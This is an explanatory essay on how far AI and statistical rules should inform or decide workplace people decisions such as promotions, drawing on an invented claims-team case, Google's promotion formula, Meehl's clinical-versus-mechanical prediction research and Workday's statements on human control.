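# Keeping managers in charge of people decisions informed by AI

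## What it means to inform a people decision rather than make it

Many employers now run software over their staff records to help decide whom to hire, promote, pay more or dismiss. The software can be anything from a spreadsheet formula to a large language model. A common principle is that its analysis should inform the manager and never instruct her. This principle is harder to apply to a real decision than it sounds, so it helps to start with a small invented case.

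Helen runs a team of nine in an insurer's claims department. A senior post has opened, and she must propose Tom or Irene for it. The personnel department sends her an analysis of both. Over the past year, Tom closed 31 claims a week and Irene closed 24. Tom's ratings are a little higher, and he missed fewer days. Helen knows three things that are not in the analysis: Irene took most of the disputed claims, trained two newcomers in the spring, and spent part of the summer travelling to a sick parent.

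Helen faces a people decision, which is an employer's decision about a named person's hiring, pay, rating, promotion, assignment, discipline or dismissal. The definition specifies a named person because a mistake about Irene, for example, harms Irene herself. An insurer that studies whether a training course speeds up claims is learning about its workforce at large, and a mistake there costs some money. Prasad Setty, who founded Google's people analytics team, makes the same distinction in Wharton's *Keeping People at the Forefront of People Analytics*. He says analytics can describe how populations behave, but in choices about individual lives it should help people decide better.

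People analytics is the use of data about workers and applicants to describe, explain or predict employment matters. Amir Goldberg, who teaches the subject at Stanford, defines it more narrowly by its purpose, "informing people-related decisions", and adds that machines make the predictions while the manager makes the decisions (Doyle, 2022, *Class Takeaways*). His definition requires the manager to decide, so software that promoted Tom on its own would not count as people analytics. The wider definition seems more useful, because employers do buy tools that automate part of a manager's job. From here on, "the system" means whatever software produces the analysis.

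### What goes in

Helen's analysis drew on output, ratings and attendance, but a system can take in much more. A beginner's guide from Dummies lists payroll, applicant tracking and performance systems, employee surveys, email and calendar data, and traffic on the company's internal websites. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a summary of a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, covers tools that track working speed, location, fatigue, and the content or tone of calls and emails. Beyond data collection, it covers tools that set targets, keep leaderboards, reward good work and sanction poor work.

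Such tools are common. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Tools that evaluate workers, which come closest to Helen's case, are rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. These figures don't measure how often managers let a tool decide.

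### Seven outputs, in order of authority

Helen can receive the same records about Tom and Irene in very different forms. The table orders these forms by how much they leave her to do, starting with the most and ending with nothing.

| Output | What Helen receives |
|---|---|
| Description of the team | Claims closed, backlog and overtime for all nine people, month by month |
| List of relevant factors | A note that good seniors in the past had handled disputed claims and coached others, with Tom's and Irene's record on each |
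| Individual score | Readiness for promotion: Tom 81, Irene 74 |
| Ranking | Tom first, Irene second |
| Recommendation | "Promote Tom" |
| Default | Tom's promotion goes through at noon on Friday unless Helen objects |
| Automatic decision | A notice that Tom has the post |

Informing a people decision means giving the manager evidence and leaving her to weigh it and choose. The description and the list of factors both do this, although neither is neutral. Somebody chose to count claims closed, a measure that treats a bitter dispute over a house fire the same as a cracked windscreen. The list draws Helen's attention towards coaching and away from whatever its makers left out. She still decides how much weight to give coaching relative to speed.

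To turn the records into scores of 81 and 74, somebody had to decide how many points speed and coaching each earn, then apply that formula to everyone. Using a fixed rule to turn evidence into an answer is called mechanical combination. If Helen had weighed the evidence in her head without a fixed rule, she would have been using holistic judgement. When she is given a readiness score, the evidence has already been weighed before she opens the file, and she only has to make the choice.

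Whether a score informs Helen's decision or makes it depends largely on what it measures. An estimate that Irene has a one-in-five chance of leaving within the year gives Helen one more thing to weigh, but a score for "readiness for promotion" answers the question Helen is supposed to decide. Managers tend to ask for the second kind. In *Five Lessons from Experts in People Analytics*, Riddhima Sharma reports from a panel at MIT that decision makers often want "the number" that permits an easy yes or no, and then treat it as the truth, though any such number depends on how people collected the data and what they assumed.

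The ranking doesn't show the size of the gap, because Tom would be first whether he led by seven points or by half a point. The recommendation leaves Irene out.

Neither of them binds Helen, however. To instruct a manager is to give her an answer that takes effect unless she resists it, or that is hard for her to refuse. The default is an instruction by design. Whether a recommendation is one depends on how hard the employer's procedures make it to refuse, whatever its wording. If Helen can propose Irene as easily as Tom, "Promote Tom" is advice. It becomes an instruction if an override, meaning a decision that departs from what the system recommends, requires a two-page justification and a director's signature, and Helen's own appraisal records how often she does it. A bare score can also become an instruction if the firm demands reasons whenever a manager passes over the person with the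 higher score.

There is no single step at which AI stops informing Helen's decision and starts making it. If its score covers the whole question, the score replaces her own weighing of the evidence. She loses the choice itself once refusing becomes difficult, or at the latest once there is a default decision.

Engineers have a similar scale for machines. According to O’Reilly’s *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation in 1978 to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. A version for air traffic control on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, runs from a computer that lists alternatives, through one that prioritises them and one that recommends a single course, to one that acts unless a human vetoes it in time. Between recommendation and default, it includes a step that the table above leaves out, in which the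 computer carries out its own recommendation if the human approves, as with the "approve" button familiar in offices.

Writers on people analytics usually sort systems by analytical power instead. *The dark sides of people analytics* (Giermindl, Strich and colleagues, 2021) found three levels in the literature. Descriptive analytics shows what happened. Predictive analytics estimates what will happen and why, typically with a score for how likely an event is. Prescriptive analytics recommends what should be done, and in extreme cases also does it. The paper added a fourth level, which CoBS Insights' *People Analytics* (2023) calls autonomous analytics. Power and authority often increase together, but they are separate. A crude rule that dismisses anyone after five late arrivals needs no AI and has complete authority over the person, while a very capable language model that writes Helen a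 fair summary of Irene's year has almost no authority. For promotions, the far end of the table remains mostly hypothetical in some countries. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes algorithms that fully determine pay or promotion as still far from reality in Germany.

### Who signs and who decides

In every row of the table except the last, Helen can truthfully say that the decision was hers, but her judgement may not have settled it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A person with formal authority can lack real authority when her adviser knows more than she does.

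Their paper models two people, a boss and a subordinate, who must choose among several projects that look alike at the outset. The subordinate investigates and has probability *e* of learning what each project is worth. The boss can also investigate, and has probability *E* of learning the same. Raising either probability takes effort. If the boss learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best. Otherwise, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, since a blind pick could turn out much worse. The subordinate's judgement therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the boss always holds the right to decide.

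In this example, Helen takes the boss's role and the AI system takes the subordinate's. The system gives a usable recommendation in 90% of cases, and Helen has time to study 20% of cases properly. Her own judgement determines the outcome in 20% of cases and the recommendation determines it in 72%, but her signature looks the same whether or not she studied the case. In the remaining 8%, she has neither studied the case nor received a usable recommendation, so nobody is promoted. If she studied 60% of cases, the system's share would fall to 36%.

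Helen studies so few because the better the system seems to be, the less reason she has to check it. In the model, the gain from looking a little harder is (1 − *αe*) × *B*, where *B* is what the boss gets from her own best choice and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the share of *B* she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes through instead. With *e* still at 0.9, a closer look is worth 0.55*B* if Helen expects the system's pick to give her half of what she wants. If she expects it to give her nine tenths, a closer look is worth 0.19*B*, about a third as much. Aghion and Tirole show that a sensible boss will rubber-stamp, or approve without really examining the case, so rubber-stamping need not be a sign of laziness.

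They also show that it is more likely when a boss has too many subordinates to give each much attention, or when a decision is too urgent for a thorough look. According to the paper, the outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Helen is in the same position if she first thinks about the senior post on the day the recommendation comes.

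The default corresponds to what the paper calls contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can reverse his decision afterwards, but reversing it brings a loss of its own. She therefore steps in only when the loss from a bad choice would be larger. For Helen, that would mean stopping an outrageous promotion on Friday morning and letting a mildly mistaken one go through.

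The comparison with software has limits. A subordinate works less hard if his boss keeps overruling him, which is one of the main reasons the paper gives for handing over formal authority. Software has no initiative to lose, so Helen can keep the right to decide without making the system perform worse. Software also has no career or interests of its own, so any gap between what Helen wants and what it recommends has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from what its builders set it to predict. A model of who won promotion in the past, for example, may fit badly with a team that now needs a teacher. Helen can still lose real authority while keeping formal authority, and managers seem to sense the problem. In the OECD survey, the most common concern among users of such tools, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong.

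Helen can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. To guard against both, she needs corroboration. Before acting on "Promote Tom", she checks it against evidence about the case, for instance by reading a sample of the files that Tom and Irene handled.

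### What the manager might add

All this would matter little if Helen had nothing to add to what the system already has. People who want her to decide usually say she adds three things.

Empathy is the ability to understand what a decision will mean to the person it affects, and to let that influence both the decision and how the manager breaks the news. Helen can see that Irene, passed over in the same month as a funeral, might take the decision as a judgement on her whole year. Team knowledge is knowing how the people in the team work together, including whom the newcomers ask when they are stuck and who would accept Tom as a senior. Understanding of context is knowing the reasons behind the figures. A manager who remembers which claims made up Irene's 24 a week will interpret that number differently.

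The last two are largely private information, meaning what the manager knows about a person or team that isn't in the system's data. If the insurer started recording which claims were in dispute, Helen would lose part of her advantage. Empathy is harder to replace with data, because even if a system had a complete file on the sick parent, somebody would still have to decide what the employer owes Irene because of the illness. Closeness to the team can also bias a manager. Helen may understand Irene's year better than any system could, or her view of it may only reflect that she likes Irene. Goldberg tells his students that everyone who judges other people is biased, by race, gender, looks or accent, and he recommends algorithms partly as a corrective.

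People who have thought about cases like Helen's hold three views. Setty, whose team at Google once built a model to decide promotions, told SHRM's *In First Person* that analytics should assist human judgement without replacing it, because someone has to be responsible for the decision and no model captures everything that matters. Others would let a tested rule decide, arguing that it treats every case alike and makes fewer mistakes than a manager who weighs the evidence in her head. A third group doubts that Helen's approval protects Tom or Irene unless she has the time, knowledge and power to refuse.

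## The case for leaving the decision with the manager

Setty came to his view after trying the opposite. He told SHRM that his team at first hoped data and analytics would settle every people decision at Google. In an earlier talk at Google's re:Work conference, reported by Quartz, he said more bluntly, "we wanted analytics to spit out people decisions." Google employed thousands of people who built algorithms for a living, so it should have been the place most likely to welcome automated people decisions.

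### Google's promotion formula

Setty's team started with promotions for software engineers. Every six months, committees of senior engineers met off-site to review hundreds of nominations, each with a packet of evidence about the candidate. The team analysed the packets and built a formula to predict the committees' decisions. It did well on past cases and stayed stable over several rounds of promotions. For about 30% of packets, it predicted the committee's decision with 90% accuracy. The team planned to use the formula for those packets, call in fewer committee members, and expand its use as it improved.

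The senior engineers hated the formula. Setty recalls that they didn't want to "hide behind a black box" when a colleague asked why he hadn't been promoted. They were experts in algorithms, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their objection. Google never used the formula to decide a promotion. Instead, the engineers wanted to better understand the factors that mattered, so that they could train new committee members to judge more consistently. In terms of Helen's table, the project went from an automatic decision to a list of relevant factors.

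Setty later advised his own bosses in a similar way. On the podcast episode *How Will AI Shape the Future of People Analytics?* (Digital HR Leaders), he described giving Google's chief executive and board three options, saying which he preferred, and leaving the choice to them. This is still a recommendation, but it leaves them more to decide than "Promote Tom" would, because they can see the alternatives.

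The 90% figure measures how often the formula agreed with the committee. Setty told SHRM that the formula could make "the same decision" as a committee, while Quartz quotes him as saying "the right decision". Only the first claim has support. Out of 1,000 packets, the formula would have handled 300, agreeing with the committee on about 270 and disagreeing on about 30. Nobody knows who was right about those 30, and agreement doesn't show that the other 270 decisions were right. If committees had always undervalued engineers who coach others, a formula that copied them would have done the same, and its measured accuracy would have been higher as a result.

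To find out whether the decisions were right, Google would have had to track how well the promoted engineers did in the higher job. It still couldn't have checked the decisions to turn engineers down, because those engineers never worked in that job.

Even as a measure of agreement, 90% means little without two other numbers, which Setty doesn't give. The first is how often the committees approved packets in that group. If they approved 85%, a formula that approved everyone would have matched them 85% of the time. The second is how often two committees would have agreed about the same packet. If that was also 90%, the formula was as good a substitute for a committee as another committee would have been.

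In the Google case, the engineers objected to the formula making the decision, even when it would have agreed with them. The case doesn't show that they decided better than the formula, and they don't seem to have claimed that they did.

These engineers were not the candidates' managers either. Inc.'s *Here's Why Bosses at Google Are Not Allowed to Hire, Fire, or Promote Employees* reports that a candidate's own manager doesn't sit on the committee. Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's personnel function, made this a general rule. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Google's Rules Can Work in Your Office* lists "Take power away from managers" among the lessons of his book. In Business Insider's *Google's HR boss explains why he thinks managers should have as little power as possible*, he says that people want to impress the boss who controls their pay and promotion, so the boss gets a distorted picture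 of their work. Google kept people in charge of promotions but took the decision away from the person most likely to have empathy, team knowledge and an understanding of context, so its experience is much better evidence for having a human decide than for having Helen decide.

### The arguments and what they assume

Setty's first reason for keeping a person in charge is accountability, because "someone needs to own the decisions". If Helen owns the choice between Tom and Irene, she can hear a complaint about it, reconsider, and lose some standing if she chose badly. Nobody can hold a formula to account in that way. The director who adopted the formula could instead answer for its results, as she does for the firm's holiday rules, but she would never have looked at Irene's year, and Irene's complaint would reach someone who knew nothing about her case. The argument therefore assumes that somebody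 should answer for each decision as well as for the rule behind it. It also assumes that Helen really decides, because if she rubber-stamps a recommendation, as the busy boss in Aghion and Tirole's model does, she takes the blame for a choice she didn't make.

The senior engineers were also thinking about the conversation in which a disappointed colleague asks why. In The Washington Post's *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (2026), John McCarthy of Cornell says that people don't want a black box to judge them, and that sometimes even the system's users don't know what is inside it. But secrecy can't be the whole objection, because Google's team could tell the engineers which factors mattered. Software makers now offer explanations too. Syndio, which makes fair-pay software, sells an AI agent that recommends salary offers and explains how it reached them. Its chief executive says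 that clear and consistent reasoning makes people feel respected.

A better version of the argument distinguishes explaining a result from giving someone a reason to accept it. Telling Irene "You scored 74 and Tom scored 81" explains why she didn't get the post, but gives her no reason to think that speed deserved so much weight. Helen can defend that weighting, or admit that Irene has a point and change her mind. This only works if Helen gives her real reasons for the decision. If she follows the score and makes up reasons afterwards, she is less honest with Irene than if she had just told her the scores. Psychologists have run experiments on a separate question, whether people feel better treated when a human decides.

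Setty also argues from the limits of prediction. He says even the best models in social science explain only 30% of the variance, a measure of how much people differ on some outcome. The other 70% comes from things the model doesn't capture, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. Suppose the insurer rates its seniors after a year, with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10. Without a model, the best forecast for Irene is 50, and it will typically miss by about 10 points. With a model that explains 30% of the variance, the typical miss is 10 × √0.7, or about 8.4 points. If forecasts and results both follow a bell curve, the person with the higher forecast turns out better in about 68% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% for a random guess.

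That leaves plenty of room for Helen to improve on the model, but it doesn't show that she can. Some of the missing 70% is luck nobody could foresee, such as a bad storm season in the new senior's first year. Helen's forecasts would also miss, perhaps by more. Setty himself calls 30% excellent because it makes decisions more objective. The argument holds only if Helen can see some of what the model misses without discarding what it gets right.

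Setty also distinguishes between populations and individuals. Google's chief executive once asked for a pay package that staff would find especially attractive. Setty's team ran a conjoint study, a marketing method that shows how people trade one feature of a package against another. Employees valued a dollar of base salary at more than a dollar, so Google raised everyone's salary, although pay consultants usually favour performance pay. The finding was surely wrong about some engineers, but the policy could still be good overall. A decision about Irene, however, concerns one person. Speed may well predict who makes a good senior across the insurer but still mislead in her case, because she took the disputed claims.

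Helen knows about those claims, so the argument supports letting her decide, provided she isn't just biased towards Irene. But the insurer makes many promotions a year, so it too has a whole population to consider. A rule that is wrong about Irene might still be wrong about fewer people than the insurer's managers are. I think this is Setty's weakest argument on its own, because it shows only that rules make mistakes, which nobody denies.

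Finally, Helen has to go on running the team. She will have to help whoever loses out to recover, and to explain to two newcomers why the person who trained them did or didn't get the post. John Hausknecht, also of Cornell, told The Washington Post that software can capture what an employee produced more easily than how she produced it, including whether she built good relationships. A manager who sees how her staff work every day, and must live with the result of the decision, has the knowledge and the motive to choose carefully. The Inc. article, however, argues from Google's example that managers get on better with their staff when they can't decide alone, because an imbalance of power damages relationships. That is a good reason to give Helen a strong voice without making her the only judge.

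### How employers and software makers state the principle

People in the trade now routinely state this principle. SHRM, a professional body for personnel managers, printed Setty's account under a heading about how people analytics "amplifies the human aspect". Digitalisation World's *Humans should be involved in Ai decision-making* reports a survey of 1,000 business decision-makers in which 93% said humans should oversee AI when it contributes to significant decisions.

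Workday takes the same position. It is the largest seller of personnel software by revenue, according to figures in Rediff's *Workday CEO Warns AI Will Overtake Low-Cost, Outsourced Jobs* (2026). Aashna Kircher, who manages its HR products, told The Washington Post, which Workday lists as a client, that a person should have the final say and remain accountable. "AI can't make decisions around people's performance," she said. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Workday tells its developers to design features so that humans make the critical decisions and can accept or adjust the software's output. Workday's *AI in Hiring* leaves decisions that need "expertise, nuance, and empathy" to recruiters, which is close to the case for Helen.

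A manager can have the final say and still have little to do. Workday's *Meet Talent Management Agent* (2026) describes an agent that warns managers about staff who may leave and drafts performance reviews, while recommendations "stay under human control". A manager who edits the draft has the final say, but the software has already selected and worded the evidence. In October, Workday (2026) announced agents that work as "autopilots" in hiring and payroll. The examples are mostly routine, such as finding candidates for an open job or spotting missing pay data. But customers choose which tasks run automatically and when a person makes the final call, so how much of the decision stays with managers depends partly on the employer's settings.

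Many managers are already less careful than the principle requires. In a survey by the careers company ResumeBuilder, cited by The Washington Post, more than 60% of managers said they used AI tools to inform decisions about their staff. Only a third of those who managed people with AI had received formal training in it, and about a fifth often let it decide without human input.

Workday has a commercial reason to promise human control, since the executives who buy its software say they want it, and a legal reason as well. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability after employers using it had rejected him 80 to 100 times. In July 2024 the judge found it plausible, on Mobley's allegations, that the software was "participating in the decision-making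 process", according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Her order in *Mobley v. Workday* (Northern District of California, 2024) repeats a line the complaint took from Workday's website, offering to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

Workday denies the claims. Its *Trust by Design* says that its AI doesn't make employment decisions or automatically reject candidates, and responds to the lawsuit on the same page. In November 2026 Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a class, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. This defence is stronger the more firmly the decision belongs to the customer's manager, so although Workday may be right about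 its software, its statements are weak evidence that managers really decide. Records of how often managers depart from a recommendation, and what they looked at first, would be much better evidence.

### What has to be true of managers

The arguments based on ownership and reasons could justify a human decision even if it were somewhat less accurate, because they concern what the employer owes Irene. An employer would still have to say how many extra mistakes it would accept on those grounds. The other arguments are that decisions will be better if managers make them, and whether that is true depends on facts about managers.

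The case for leaving the decision with Helen depends on her knowing something relevant that the system doesn't, as she does about the disputed claims. Many managers know less than she does, especially those with large teams or staff they rarely see. Studies of overrides give some idea of how often a manager's extra knowledge leads to a better decision than the one the system recommended.

Helen must also use what she knows and give it about the right weight. The disputed claims might explain the whole gap between 31 and 24 claims a week, or only two of those seven claims. If Helen just prefers Irene, she can attribute as much of the gap to them as she likes. Setty wants analytics to point out biases like this, and Kircher, in HRM Asia's *From AI speed to human impact*, says employers have to train people's judgement deliberately.

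Lastly, the case depends on Helen still judging for herself after she sees the score. If she reads "Tom 81, Irene 74" first and then searches the files for signs that Tom is ready, her knowledge of the disputed claims may no longer affect her choice. She also can't honestly give Irene reasons of her own, so the arguments from ownership and reasons fail along with the argument from knowledge.

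## The case for letting a tested rule decide

Even if Helen knows more about Irene than the system does, she still has to combine what she knows with everything else in the file. Psychologists were testing how well people do this long before employers had software for it. In these tests, people have mostly done no better than simple formulas, and often worse.

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared clinicians' holistic judgement with the mechanical use of an equation or points table as ways of predicting what a person will do. He found about 20 studies that had tried both. In every one, the statistical method was at least as accurate as the clinicians, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

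In a 1943 study, T. R. Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict new students' grades. The counsellors had each student's aptitude score and school grades, along with personality and interest tests, their own interview with the student, and an eight-page form that covered everything from hobbies to whether the student had a quiet place to study. Sarbin's equation used only the aptitude score and school grades, yet it predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

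Grove and Meehl argue that a manager can use both a score and her own judgement only while the two agree. This challenges people who want analytics to inform managers and may think their view is compatible with Meehl's. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit him and turn him away. Someone has to choose which prediction to follow, and the obvious way is to check which method has been right more often.

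By 1996, researchers had 136 studies comparing predictions by formulas and by clinicians, on outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to success in job training. They counted a difference only if it was about as large as 60% correct predictions against 50%. Formulas predicted better in 64 studies and clinicians in 8, with the other 64 roughly tied. The eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common that would help an employer decide when to trust people instead. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%.

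People rarely beat a formula, but they often match it. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favour because it usually costs less. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But an employer who thinks it owes Irene a decision that a person takes responsibility for could just as reasonably count the ties in Helen's favour.

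### The evidence from hiring and admissions

In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues asked the same question about work and study alone in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They included only studies that used both methods to predict the same outcome, and they never let a formula use information the judges lacked. This left 17 studies with 25 separate samples. For each outcome, the table gives the average validity, which is the correlation between the prediction and what later happened. A validity of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

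| Outcome | Samples | Rule | Rule, strictest estimate | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The table has two columns for rules because a formula fitted to one group of people partly reflects chance patterns in that group, and so predicts less well for the next. The strictest estimate fully corrects for this. The main figure applies if the employer keeps refining the weights as results come in. On the strictest estimate, the rule's advantage disappears for advancement but remains large for job performance. Helen is deciding a promotion, but she wants to know who will do the senior job well, so the job performance figures are more relevant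 to her.

Kuncel and colleagues describe the increase from 0.28 to 0.44 as an improvement in prediction of more than 50%. The difference looks smaller in a single decision. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, the rule would pick the better of two random candidates about 65% of the time, and holistic judgement about 59%. Over many decisions the difference adds up. Suppose an employer hires 30 out of 100 applicants, and half of the 100 could do the job acceptably. The employer would get about 15 acceptable hires by drawing lots, about 19 by holistic judgement, and about 21 by using the rule. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer this selective typically loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by combining the evidence holistically.

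The judges in these studies knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had more information than the formula used. But in the workplace samples they were assessors and clinicians, often at assessment centres, where candidates go through a series of tests, interviews and exercises. Assessing someone this way is different from working with them for a year, as Helen has with Tom and Irene. The results are good evidence about how people combine the contents of a file, but much weaker evidence about private information. *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, by the philosophers Bishop and Trout, includes a similar condition in its Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling, which holds that when statistical rules and human experts use the same evidence, the rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as the experts, and typically more so.

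*A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies of assessors who used holistic judgement, and found that their recommendations were also useful predictors.

### Why people do worse with the same evidence

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. The model breaks a judge's accuracy into parts, including how well the evidence predicts the outcome when combined in the best way, how closely the judge's usual weights match the best ones, and how consistently she applies them. If she has no further insight, her validity is the product of these three numbers. Suppose the evidence has a validity of 0.44 at best, and Helen scores 0.8 on both the quality of her weights and her consistency. Her validity would be 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.28. The 0.8s are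 invented, but they show that two fairly mild faults could produce the whole gap in predicting job performance.

Helen could make up some of the loss through insights that no fixed weights capture. In the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, such insights typically add little or nothing. They also report that a formula fitted to a judge's own past judgements predicts outcomes better than the judge does. The formula keeps the judge's usual weights, including the mistaken ones, and removes only the departures from them, so those departures must do more harm than good on the whole.

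Inconsistency also makes judges disagree. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation noise, and distinguish it from bias, which pushes judgements in the same direction. Suppose Helen and another manager, Marcus, each rank the same four applicants for a claims job. Every applicant has marks out of ten for a work test, an interview and their record in earlier jobs. The rule adds up the marks.

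| Applicant | Test | Interview | Record | Total | Rule's rank | Helen's rank | Marcus's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bilal | 6 | 9 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Chloe | 7 | 5 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Dan | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In his interview, Bilal told a gripping story about handling claims after a flood, and Helen ranks him first. She blames Chloe's poor interview on nerves and relies on Chloe's test instead, but she doesn't do the same for Ana. Marcus ranks Bilal last because of his weak record, yet he accepts Dan's explanation for an equally weak one.

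Helen ranks Chloe above Ana, but Ana has higher marks on all three measures, so no fixed set of weights could produce that order. Marcus likewise ranks Dan above Bilal, who does at least as well on everything. The two managers' disagreement therefore can't be just a matter of valuing different things. Unless Chloe's nerves and Dan's explanation bear on how they would do the job, the managers have only added noise.

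The rule's weights may also be wrong. If the interview counted double, Bilal would come first with 29 points to Ana's 27. But he would come first whichever manager had the file. Formulas also predict surprisingly well even with poor weights. The sociologist Burgess gave 21 factors equal weight and counted them in a 1928 study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois, which Grove and Meehl describe. His tally was much better than three prison psychiatrists at predicting who would fail on parole, though slightly worse at predicting who would succeed.

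### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that some facts justify overruling a formula. Suppose a sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep relying on the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are rare.

Grove and Meehl explain that this case is so clear because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. Irene's disputed claims are easy to verify, but nobody knows how much of the gap between her and Tom they explain. They are a good reason to improve the rule by weighting claims by difficulty, but a weaker reason to ignore it. It would be a real broken-leg case if Irene had told Helen she was emigrating in March, or if Tom had lost a licence the senior post requires.

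Meehl thought people would claim the exception too often, because they notice the cases where they could have corrected the formula and overlook those where they would have overridden a correct prediction. Grove and Meehl also argue from the studies that clinicians tend to be wrong when they depart from a formula. When clinicians agree with the formula, both are right equally often. If clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with it, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, but in the studies they aren't.

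Grove and Meehl then notice a gap in their own argument. Many departures from a rule may come from the kind of inconsistency that put Chloe above Ana, rather than from deliberate exceptions. Suppose Helen and a rule disagree about 200 yes-or-no predictions. In 40 of them, she thinks she has found a broken leg, and she is right in 28. In the other 160, she is only being inconsistent, and she is right in 64. Helen is right 92 times in all and the rule 108 times, so she looks like the worse judge. But if she followed the rule except in those 40 cases, she would be right 124 times.

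If research confirmed this pattern, Grove and Meehl would teach judges to override a formula only for a clear "broken leg", meaning a fact the formula leaves out that plainly changes the prediction. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea. Economists have since studied 15 firms where managers could overrule a job test.

### Using the manager's ratings as evidence

Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it, so they suggest that experts gather evidence about candidates and use a rule to combine it. Helen would then rate Tom and Irene on things the system has no data on, but she would have no veto over the result.

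Suppose Helen rates Tom and Irene out of 100 for coaching and handling difficult claims before she sees the system's scores. She gives Tom 40 and Irene 90. If the system's score counts for 70% of the total and Helen's rating for 30%, Tom's 81 becomes 68.7 and Irene's 74 becomes 78.8, so Irene gets the post. Helen's knowledge has changed the result without her overruling anything, and she would have to rate any other candidate on the same scale.

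The ratings can be quite impressionistic. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, which Grove and Meehl also describe, Wittman built a scale from 30 items about patients with schizophrenia. Some were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The psychiatrists' impressions were useful, but using a fixed scale to combine them produced more accurate predictions than the psychiatrists made themselves.

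One of the studies in Kuncel and colleagues' analysis is closer to Helen's case. In 1982, Tziner and Dolan studied 193 women whom the military was assessing as future officers. Their formula combined supervisors' evaluations with interviews, tests and exercises, and had a validity of 0.47. A group of assessors with the same evidence had a validity of 0.38. The formula's figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers calculated it on the same women they used to set the weights.

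An employer can build such a rule without data on thousands of past promotions. Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from published research or asking several experts to set them. They also recommend averaging several people's ratings, which reduces noise.

The arrangement still depends on Helen's honesty. If she wants Irene to win, she can rate Irene 90 for that reason, which in effect restores her veto. A written description of what earns each mark would make this harder, as would a second rater and a later check on whether Helen's ratings predicted anything.

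Managers may also refuse to give up the final choice, a reluctance psychologists have studied as algorithm aversion. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1980s survey in which only 2% of people who assessed individual candidates used purely mechanical methods. They don't expect a wholesale change, so they also suggest letting experts start from the rule's score and make limited adjustments, as long as they explain each one in writing.

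### Objections to the rule

Setty's distinction between populations and individuals is an old objection to statistical prediction. Grove and Meehl answer it with the example of a prisoner forced by a dictator to play Russian roulette, who can choose between a six-chamber revolver holding one live round and another holding five. He should choose the revolver with one round, even though he will play only once. Helen is filling only one post, but she too has reason to prefer the method that is right more often.

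They concede that it can be hard to say which population a person belongs to. Irene is one of the insurer's claims handlers, but she is also one of the few who take disputed claims, and speed may be a weaker predictor of who becomes senior in that smaller group. Its members are more like her, but the insurer has fewer past cases to learn from.

A more serious objection is that a rule fitted to past promotions, as Google's was, can reproduce past bias. The insurer can avoid some of this by fitting its rule to how well people later performed. It can also test the rule for bias, for example by changing one detail in a file and running it again, and correct what it finds. It can't test Helen as cleanly, because she may remember the file. But being able to test the rule helps little unless somebody does it, and an undetected bias in the rule affects more people than Helen's would, because the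 rule applies to every candidate in the firm and she judges only her own team.

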